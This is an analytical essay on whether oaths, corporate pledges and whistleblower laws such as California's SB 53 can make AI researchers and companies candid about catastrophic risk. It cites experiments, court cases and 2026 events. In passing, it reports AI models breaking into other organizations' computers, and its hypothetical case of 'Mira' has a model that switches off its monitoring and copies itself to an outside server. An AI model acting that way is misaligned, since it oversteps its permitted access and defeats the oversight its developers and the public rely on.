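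Ten years later, 25 laboratories repeated the experiment with materials the original researchers supplied and approved. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) combined the results in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. In the main analysis of 4,674 people, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 *more* puzzles on average than the others, a difference consistent with no effect.

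The failed replication counts against the idea that reminding people of a moral rule makes them behave better. An AI company that printed the Asilomar principles on its office walls would be relying on that idea. The replication is not evidence against oaths, because nobody in these experiments swore one.

In one experiment, showing developers the ACM code, which requires computing professionals to report signs of danger, did not measurably change their decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the text. Everyone then chose what to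 do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from dilemmas that programmers had described online. The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the situations, including one about the responsibility to report.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. In the scenario about reporting, 35 of the 49 professionals shown the code (71%) chose the more popular answer, compared with 33 of the 56 not shown it (59%), and a larger study might find that a gap like this is real. Participants also only said what they would do, and they had not joined the ACM or agreed to its code. But many programmers will only ever read the code, and reading it seems to achieve very little.

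Stories about real scandals may be more effective than principles. One of the situations resembled Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which engineers wrote software that lowered pollution only when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who recognized the case said they would write such software. But they were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, so they may have been more conscientious than their classmates. The Volkswagen case also shows the weakness of a duty to tell only the "appropriate parties". According to McNamara and colleagues, engineers there objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities.

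### The Dutch banker's oath

Dutch bankers swear an oath that a tribunal can enforce. At first only senior executives had to swear it, but since January 1, 2015, the law has required it of every employee. In the text reprinted in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022), bankers promise to make the customer's interests central, to keep confidential what others entrust to them, and to "act openly and accountably, knowing my responsibility to society". The oath doesn't tell them what to do when openness and confidentiality conflict, and that conflict is the main problem an AI researcher would face.

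An independent foundation enforces the oath and the code of conduct that goes with it. The Dutch banking association's disciplinary rules, NVB's *Tuchtrechtreglement bancaire sector*, provide for a disciplinary committee and an appeals committee. Herregodts and Winter, who studied the system at the University of Groningen, describe the foundation's general director as a gatekeeper. The director gathers information about each report and then drops the report, offers the banker a settlement, or takes a complaint to the disciplinary committee. Penalties range from a reprimand to a fine of up to 25,000 euros and a ban from banking of up to three years.

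The tribunal has punished bankers for offences such as forging signatures and looking through customers' accounts without a work reason. Unlike a researcher's unspoken fear about AI, these offences leave a trace in the bank's records.

Many bankers took the oath lightly at first. DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) reports on a study by Tom Loonen and Mark Rutgers, who interviewed 800 bankers. Two-thirds of the staff who swore the oath did not feel bound by it. The finance minister replied that those who broke it would face disciplinary proceedings and could look for another job. If bankers felt this way about an oath enforced by a tribunal, AI practitioners may well feel the same about an unenforced oath. But bankers had to swear or leave the industry, and people who choose to take an oath may feel more committed to it.

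The oath's effect on bankers' conduct is hard to measure because the law required all of them to take it, leaving no comparison group. Weitzel and Kirchler tested the narrower question of whether reminding advisers of the oath changed their advice. They sent 51 trained actors, posing as customers, to 201 branches of two large banks. Each customer wanted to borrow 8,000 euros for a car but had 12,000 euros in savings and no plans for the money. An independent budgeting institute advised people in this position to keep about 3,800 euros in reserve, so the customer could afford the car without a loan. The bank would earn more if the customer borrowed.

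Without a reminder, 46.3 percent of advisers favored the loan. When the customer began by mentioning the banker's oath and asking what it was for, 29.9 percent did. Other customers complained that their own bank cared more about profits than clients, and asked how this bank protected its customers' interests. This reminder did not significantly reduce the share of advisers who favored the loan, so mentioning the oath seems to have had an effect beyond that of a general reminder about customers' interests.

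This is the most encouraging evidence for an AI oath, because it concerns professionals doing their normal job with a real conflict of interest. It also suggests that a journalist could open an interview with a researcher who has sworn an oath of candor by asking what the oath is for, and then ask about the risk. But nearly a third of the advisers still favored the loan a few minutes after explaining the purpose of their oath to a customer.

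A profession's culture can also push its members toward dishonesty. Swissinfo's *Banking industry ‘promotes dishonest behaviour’* describes an experiment in which bankers could gain up to $200 by cheating. Those the researchers had prompted to think about their jobs cheated more, but a similar prompt did not increase cheating among employees in other industries. Alain Cohn, one of the researchers, recommended a professional oath and ethics training. An oath might have to work against a similar culture at an AI company where staff treat reassuring the public as part of the job.

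### From small lies to costly candor

The laboratory experiments tested the first step of candor, not stating falsehoods. The Dutch study came closer to testing the second, not misleading people by choosing which facts to tell them. None of these studies tested whether people under oath volunteer information their employer would prefer to keep quiet. The participants also risked very little, while a researcher who speaks out may lose their career.

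Suppose a player in an experiment can gain 5 euros by lying, but would give up 4 euros to avoid feeling bad about it. The player lies because the gain is larger. If taking an oath raises the amount the player would give up by 2 euros, to 6 euros, the player tells the truth.

Suppose an AI researcher believes the public should hear about a danger, but speaking out would bring a 30 percent chance of losing $1 million in pay and shares, an expected loss of $300,000. The researcher would give up $50,000 to avoid the guilt of staying silent, and an oath would raise that to $70,000. This is still far less than the expected loss, so the researcher stays silent with or without the oath.

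In general, if *m* is the moral cost of silence and *c* is the amount the oath adds, the oath changes the decision only when the price of speaking is between *m* and *m* + *c*. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, everyone has the moral costs above, but their prices are spread evenly from zero to $500,000. A second group is the same, except that legal protection has halved every price.

| Invented example | Speak without an oath | Speak with an oath |
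|---|---|---|
| Prices up to $500,000 | 100 | 140 |
| Prices up to $250,000 | 200 | 280 |

In this example, protection has a larger effect than the oath, and it doubles the number of people the oath persuades, from 40 to 80. Anyone who wants an oath to work should therefore care a great deal about what happens to employees who keep it.

The example may underestimate the effect of oaths, because people who would break their word over a few euros might find it unbearable to do so over a danger to everyone alive. If the oath added the equivalent of $200,000 to the burden of staying silent, instead of $20,000, half of the first group would speak. No experiment has measured this figure, and it would be very hard to measure ethically. An oath might also make speaking less risky, since a manager would find it harder to punish one researcher for a disclosure that a hundred colleagues had also sworn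 to make.

Some people, such as Jacob Coxon, will make large sacrifices without having sworn anything, but their behavior is poor evidence of how an oath would affect other people.

### What became of AI companies' pledges

The 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge does not require signers to disclose their military work, and no organization checks whether they comply.

Google made a broader promise in June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract. It published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. On February 4, 2025, it removed the list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a company blog post that there was global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

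Hassabis had signed the weapons pledge as an individual, and Google's policy change did not break it. A system that helped a human officer choose missile targets would probably have violated Google's old principles, but the pledge covers only weapons that act without a human. Because Google had listed specific things it would not do, the public could at least see that it had removed them. A company that had promised only to use AI "responsibly" could have made the same change without revising its published principles.

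In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and nine more joined later. The companies promised to test models before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to report publicly on the capabilities, limitations and risks of major new models. The public reports were to cover models that were ready for release, and the companies did not mention what employees believed about later ones. The government created no body to check compliance.

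*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025), a study by outside researchers, scored all 16 participating companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was about 50 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

A company that scored zero may still have had good security, because the study could count only what companies disclosed. But the public could not tell whether it did, which is itself a failure of candor. A high score does not show that a pledge changed a company's behavior, since the company may have promised things it already intended to do.

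Anthropic's best-known pledge, made in the safety policy it adopted in 2023, was to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could develop adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. The company also argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

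This argument has some force, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and outsiders had reason to value it because it would bind the company when stopping was expensive. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, told TIME he was worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

In the new policy, Anthropic does promise to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. The company's excuse for dropping the pause would be weaker here, because publishing an honest account of a danger need not give rivals the lead. It might drive away some customers or investors, but a company could usually keep this promise even if no competitor made a similar one. AI companies may therefore keep promises of candor longer than promises to pause development.

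### The White House accord and the Paris Call

In September 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' computers, AI companies made several new promises about outside checks. OpenAI said it would match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators ongoing access, according to IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026).

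On September 29, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that each company would introduce "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The companies also said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

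Under the accord, auditors report their findings to the board of the company they audited. Neither news report mentions a promise to publish those findings or show them to a regulator. The auditors are also supposed to assess whether systems work as their designers intended. An auditor might ask researchers what they expected from the next model, and a truthful answer would be a gain in candor, but the public might not hear it.

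Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). "Morally binding" is fair, because executives who publicly promise to hire an auditor ought to do so. The prediction about policing is doubtful because, although rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, they will not see one another's audits.

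It is also unclear who could demand that the companies keep their promises. Trump signed the document as president and is the most obvious promisee, but a promisee can also release the companies from their promises, and Trump favors rapid expansion of the industry. He also has a political interest in the industry. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. Trump suggested that a group of about ten people might watch over the companies but did not say who they would be. A group independent of both the industry and the White House would be a much better promisee.

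Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of trusting self-policing so much after the recent hacking. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research center on technology and society, wanted legal liability and regulation instead. The Associated Press noted that companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. The accord allows for Pascal's approach, since it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

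Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

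| Pledge | What does it promise to disclose? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, 2018 | Nothing | Nobody |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Capabilities, limitations and risks of major new models, to the public | No official body; outside researchers have scored what companies made public |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Regular reports on risk, to the public | Outside reviewers, in some cases |
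| White House accord, September 2026 | Auditors' reports, to a committee of the company's own board | An external auditor, and perhaps a group that Trump would appoint |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers, "where appropriate" |

The Paris Call's promise of alerts resembles the Montreal Declaration's clause on reporting errors but, unlike the declaration, has the backing of governments and large AI companies. The promise is narrower than the clause because a model's failed escape attempt might not count as a "serious" incident. It also sets no deadline, so a company could send its alert months after an incident and still claim to have kept the promise.

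## Confidentiality, dismissal and the right to warn

An AI researcher who wants to warn the public about a danger may have to break a contract to do it. Frontier AI companies have their staff sign confidentiality agreements, pay them partly in shares, and can fire them. All three would give a researcher reason to keep quiet, even after swearing an oath of candor that requires speaking up.

### Secrets and opinions

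Companies have good reason to keep some secrets. A rival that learned how a company trained its newest model could copy years of work, and a criminal who stole the model's weights could run it without any safeguards. A researcher can be fully candid about risk without publishing the training methods or the weights.

An opinion about risk gives a rival nothing to copy. The company may find it embarrassing, but embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy.

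Test results are harder to classify. The public has a strong interest in knowing that a model escaped from its test environment, but attackers might copy the method it used. A researcher can often disclose the escape and withhold the method, though a typical confidentiality agreement would probably cover both.

Companies have also used non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticize the company even if everything they say is already public. Protecting trade secrets justifies confidentiality agreements, which forbid people to reveal information, but it does not justify a ban on criticism.

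### The Right to Warn letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, meaning shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI that February, later told a Senate committee that people who refused to sign would lose all their equity. He also testified that those who signed could "not tell anybody" they had done so, as quoted by the San Francisco Public Press. This secrecy made the terms worse for the public, because people could easily mistake a former employee's silence for confidence in the company.

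OpenAI backed down after press coverage. On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The 13 signatories were current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

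The signers wrote that AI companies know much about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to share what they know with governments, and none to share it with the public. Confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Whistleblower laws offered little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

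They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other benefits.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. To let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
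4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

The letter is unusual among the texts AI researchers have signed because it is about candor. But it calls on companies to act, and the signers do not promise to say anything themselves. A signer who later learned of a terrible danger and told nobody would not have broken any commitment in it. The signers' only concession is that employees should use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, before going public, which limits their candor slightly.

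This concession partly answers the objection that the fourth principle would let any employee with a grievance publish confidential files and call it a warning. The signers also agreed that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They did not specify who decides whether a process has failed, or whether someone has "appropriately protected" a trade secret. A company that made both decisions itself could accept all four principles and still block most disclosures.

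OpenAI is the clearest case of a company adopting one of the principles. It says it has reversed its non-disparagement policy, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*. That satisfies much of the first principle but does not address the other three, parts of which California has since made compulsory.

### What California's SB 53 protects

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only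 OpenAI as a large one (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). More companies may have qualified since.

Any employee of a frontier developer who reports a breach of the law, including SB 53, to the government is protected from retaliation. This protection covers reports that a large developer has made materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits.

Protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law is narrower. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but a court could read it more strictly. A researcher who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, might not qualify, and contractors are not covered.

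These employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

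The employee may report the danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate. The law, as reprinted by FindLaw, bars companies from making or enforcing a contract that prevents such a report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates on what the company has done, and inform officers and directors every quarter. LawAI warns that companies could probably still work out who had made a report.

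SB 53 does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public or the press, even when danger is imminent. It meets much of the second principle in the Right to Warn letter but only a little of the third.

The law also makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove. If an employee shows that a protected report was probably a factor in a dismissal, the company must produce "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge deciding whether to temporarily block a dismissal must consider its chilling effect on other staff.

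But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, half a percent of the equity Kokotajlo risked. The threat of a lawsuit for damages probably deters companies more.

### The late amendments

In July 2025 the bill still protected contractors, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The Public Press found that early drafts had also covered board members and corporate officers, and that amendments between September 2 and 5 restricted who could report and what they could report. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The committee wrote in its September analysis that the bill had become narrower in several significant ways "to address opposition concerns".

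Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said AI companies feared that broad protection would expose their trade secrets and that more people would abuse it if more qualified. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable for disclosures to newspapers but much weaker for SB 53, which protects only reports made to officials or within the company. A contractor could tell the attorney general about a dangerous model without revealing its design to a competitor.

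The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that has not happened yet, and employees need reasonable cause for their belief, not proof. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, therefore overstated the problem when she complained that a whistleblower now needs "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. The Public Press overstates it further by describing the law as protecting most reports only after somebody has been hurt. Still, nobody can say with much confidence whether an escaped model would kill 40 people or 60, and an anxious employee may well decide not to test the threshold in court. New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety and sets no numerical threshold.

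### Bills in Congress

No single federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress. The bill would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law. Contractors and former employees would qualify, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, as Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains.

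The bill went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it and had made no further progress by June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. None of these proposals was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in August 2026.

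On October 9, three members of the House introduced a separate bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026)). It could cover many technology companies, but whether it would help a researcher depends on whether "wrongdoing" includes a danger that is still legal.

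| | Right to Warn principles | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may speak? | Current and former employees | Employees in safety roles; any employee, if reporting a breach of the law | Current and former employees and contractors |
| About what? | Concerns about risk | Specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk; breaches of the law | Substantial and specific danger; breaches of the law |
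| To whom? | The board, regulators, an independent organization and the public | State or federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | Congress, the Justice Department and managers |
| Must anyone speak? | No | No | No |

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

By October 2, 2026, news had emerged that OpenAI had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that an internal investigation found they had mishandled sensitive information, and that some of it may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

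The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company responded on October 9. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both accounts. OpenAI said there had been a "breach of trust" and that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the researchers had shared or how.

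Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

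Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since someone can break an information policy for the sake of safety. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company, even when the recipient is an evaluator it invited in. But it has not shared the evidence, and colleagues who want to keep their jobs cannot tell from the phrase "breach of trust" which conversations with METR are acceptable, so the cautious response is to have fewer of them.

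SB 53 might not have helped the three even if their account is entirely right. METR is neither a government authority nor a manager, so telling METR about a danger is not a protected report. But METR is the kind of independent organization with relevant expertise that the Right to Warn signers had in mind. If California added approved evaluators to the recipients of protected reports, staff could speak to them with less fear, and companies could still object if someone sent the evaluators irrelevant secrets.

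Earlier disputes at OpenAI followed a similar course. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says that he sent the board a memo about weak security and that the company later told him it would not have fired him if he hadn't sent it. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, treated Aschenbrenner's account as one side of the story and noted that OpenAI had not replied after more than a week. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for unrelated misconduct, which she denies. An employer can almost always give another reason for a dismissal, so the burden of proof in SB 53 could matter more to employees than the size of the fine.

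### A sworn researcher with a confidentiality agreement

Suppose Mira works on an AI company's safety team in California. She has sworn to warn the public of grave dangers and signed an agreement to keep all test results confidential. In 3 of 20 tests, a new model switches off its monitoring and copies itself to an outside server. Her managers know this, but plan to let the whole company use the model from Monday.

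If the researcher has only the oath, her contract still legally binds her. The company can fire her for revealing the tests and perhaps sue her, and the oath is unlikely to persuade a judge. The oath mainly makes it harder for her to excuse her own silence. If her teammates had sworn it too, though, it would be awkward for the company to fire all eight of them in one week. She could also tell the public that she no longer trusts the company to control its models, without mentioning the tests. This would honestly express her belief, but readers would have no way to judge it, and she might still lose her job.

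Under SB 53, a researcher in a safety role whose test results show that a model evaded its developer's control can take them to the attorney general, despite her confidentiality agreement. But she also needs reasonable cause to believe that an escape could kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and this is the weak point in her case. She has a strong case if the model is good at hacking hospitals or power grids, but probably not if it is mainly good at writing advertisements.

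Reporting to the attorney general may not be enough for Mira to keep her oath. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and might file the report away without the public learning anything. Mira could publish the result without the method, but SB 53 would not clearly protect her.

If Mira had sworn to give confidential evidence to a regulator and her overall opinion to the public, the report would fulfill the first promise and SB 53 would protect it. She would still have to risk her job to give the public her opinion.

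Small changes to the case would remove Mira's protection. If she were a contractor, SB 53 would not cover her. If she had no test results, only a feeling that AI had a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster, a court would probably not call that a "specific" danger. The law therefore gives the least protection to general beliefs of this kind, which are also the ones the public hears least about.

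Legal protection makes speaking up less risky for everyone who qualifies, but it doesn't oblige anyone to do so. A teammate of Mira's who saw the same 20 tests but never took the oath has the same right to call the attorney general, and breaks no promise by staying silent. Mira would break her oath if she did the same, and once SB 53 protects her report, she can no longer blame the confidentiality agreement.

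## When the law makes a voluntary statement enforceable

Nobody can sue a researcher just for signing a statement about extinction risk and then keeping quiet. Companies face more legal risk because customers and investors rely on what they publish. US consumer law forbids companies to deceive customers, and securities law forbids them to mislead investors. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also restricted what frontier AI companies may say about catastrophic risk.

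### Deceptive claims to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. In 1998 it brought its first internet privacy case, against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. The FTC alleged that GeoCities had passed on users' personal details without permission after promising not to, and GeoCities settled. Similarly, if an AI company advertised the external audits it promised in the White House accord but never hired an auditor, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive.

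States have similar laws. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike under California's Unfair Competition Law over letters and press releases defending conditions at the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that the statements could be commercial speech, which a state may punish if it is misleading. Nike settled the next year, so no court decided whether it had misled anyone. An AI company's essays about its safety work could also count as commercial speech if they help sell its products.

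Kasky had lost nothing himself, and since 2004 private plaintiffs under that law must show they lost money or property. State officials are freer to act, and the Florida Department of Legal Affairs is suing OpenAI under Florida's deceptive-practices law over alleged misrepresentations about ChatGPT. Customers directly suffer the harms it lists, which include suicides and addiction among minors. It would be harder to prove that a company's view of extinction risk affects which chatbot people buy, though much easier if the company advertises itself as the safe choice.

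Consumer law hardly touches individual researchers. When Evan Hubinger published his estimate of more than 10 percent, he was not selling anything.

### Why a vague oath is usually puffery

Investors who have sued to hold companies to their codes of ethics have mostly lost. Courts usually treat such codes as puffery, meaning statements too vague or promotional for anyone to reasonably rely on.

Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2010, after an investigation found that he had violated the company's standards of conduct, including by filing inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a union pension fund sued, arguing that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by publishing and praising its code while its chief executive ignored it. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the federal appeals court that covers California rejected the claim. The court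 called such a code "inherently aspirational" because it sets out how staff should behave without stating that they all do. The judges worried that a ruling for the fund would turn almost any misconduct at a company with a code into securities fraud.

*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) had the same outcome. Federal officials had barred Cigna, a health insurer, from enrolling new Medicare customers for serious compliance failures. Investors cited an ethics pamphlet in which Cigna's executives stressed integrity and obedience to the law. The federal appeals court in New York called those statements "a textbook example of puffery".

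Five years earlier the same court had let investors sue JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. Its prospectus, the document that describes shares to potential buyers, mentioned pollution-control equipment and teams that monitored pollution around the clock, but left out that the equipment was failing to prevent serious pollution. The statements about the equipment and teams were specific enough for investors to rely on.

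If an AI company asked all its engineers to take the Oxford Oath and printed the text on its website, investors who sued after a scandal would very probably lose, because a promise to have "worthy motivations" is at least as aspirational as Hewlett-Packard's code. But if the company also said that every engineer had sworn the oath, that would be a factual claim, and the company could be liable if half of them had refused.

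A specific pledge is easier to enforce, but breaking it does not by itself make it a false statement. Investors would normally have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it went on advertising the promise after abandoning it. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was dropping its commitment to pause training unilaterally, so people who bought its shares that November could hardly claim to have relied on it. If the company had secretly abandoned the commitment a year earlier and kept citing it to investors, those buyers would have had a much better case.

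### Opinions and risk warnings in a prospectus

Securities law is strictest when a company first sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Federal law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits if the company attaches proper warnings, but this protection doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering.

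Many statements about AI risk are opinions, and the leading case on opinions is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful, but the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A speaker can still be liable if they don't hold the opinion, if it contains a false factual claim, or if they leave out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear.

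Justice Elena Kagan illustrated the rule on omissions with a company that says it believes a practice is lawful. If six senior lawyers approved the practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company need not mention the doubts. But the statement could mislead if the company had ignored its lawyers' advice or never consulted a lawyer.

This reasoning applies well to AI. Suppose an AI company stated in its prospectus, "We believe the catastrophic risk from our models is low." It could probably leave out one junior researcher's dissent. But Samuel Marks wrote that Anthropic's more senior employees are more concerned. If most of a company's senior safety staff thought the risk was high, leaving out their view could make the statement misleading. Among the general laws, this rule comes closest to requiring a company to disclose what its researchers believe.

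Anthropic's filing mostly warns investors about danger. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the amended version of November 10 acknowledged that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the insurance industry could underwrite. An investor would struggle to argue that this warning understated the risk.

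Warnings can still mislead if they present something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business when it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. In 2023 the appeals court that covers California let investors sue over that warning. A prospectus that warned only that AI models might break into other companies' computers, when the models had already done so, would mislead in the same way.

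One statement in Anthropic's filing is harder to classify because it is partly a forecast and partly a claim about what the company had already seen. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research, and either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet it. In the November 10 amendment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, and that it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". If internal records showed that the company had already concluded that its current models met the threshold, the claim about what it had seen would be false even if the forecast was sincere. No public evidence shows that Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

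Securities law compensates investors for losses on their shares. People who own no shares have no claim under it, even if a company's models put them in danger. It also generally doesn't punish silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Separate rules require a company selling shares to disclose the major risks to their value, but its researchers don't have to disclose their own estimates of risk.

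### What SB 53 forbids and requires

SB 53 protects the public directly, whether or not they have bought anything. Its rules on statements and reports use the same definition of catastrophic risk as its whistleblower rules, which covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government.

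California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about the catastrophic risk its frontier models pose, or about how it manages that risk. The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive announced that a model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent after reading one reassuring test and ignoring nine alarming ones, the exception would not apply. Even if the executive was sincere, the statement was not reasonable.

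The same section makes some company promises legally binding. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must comply with it and must not mislead anyone about whether they are complying. A developer covered by the section that puts a specific safety test in its framework and then skips it has broken the law.

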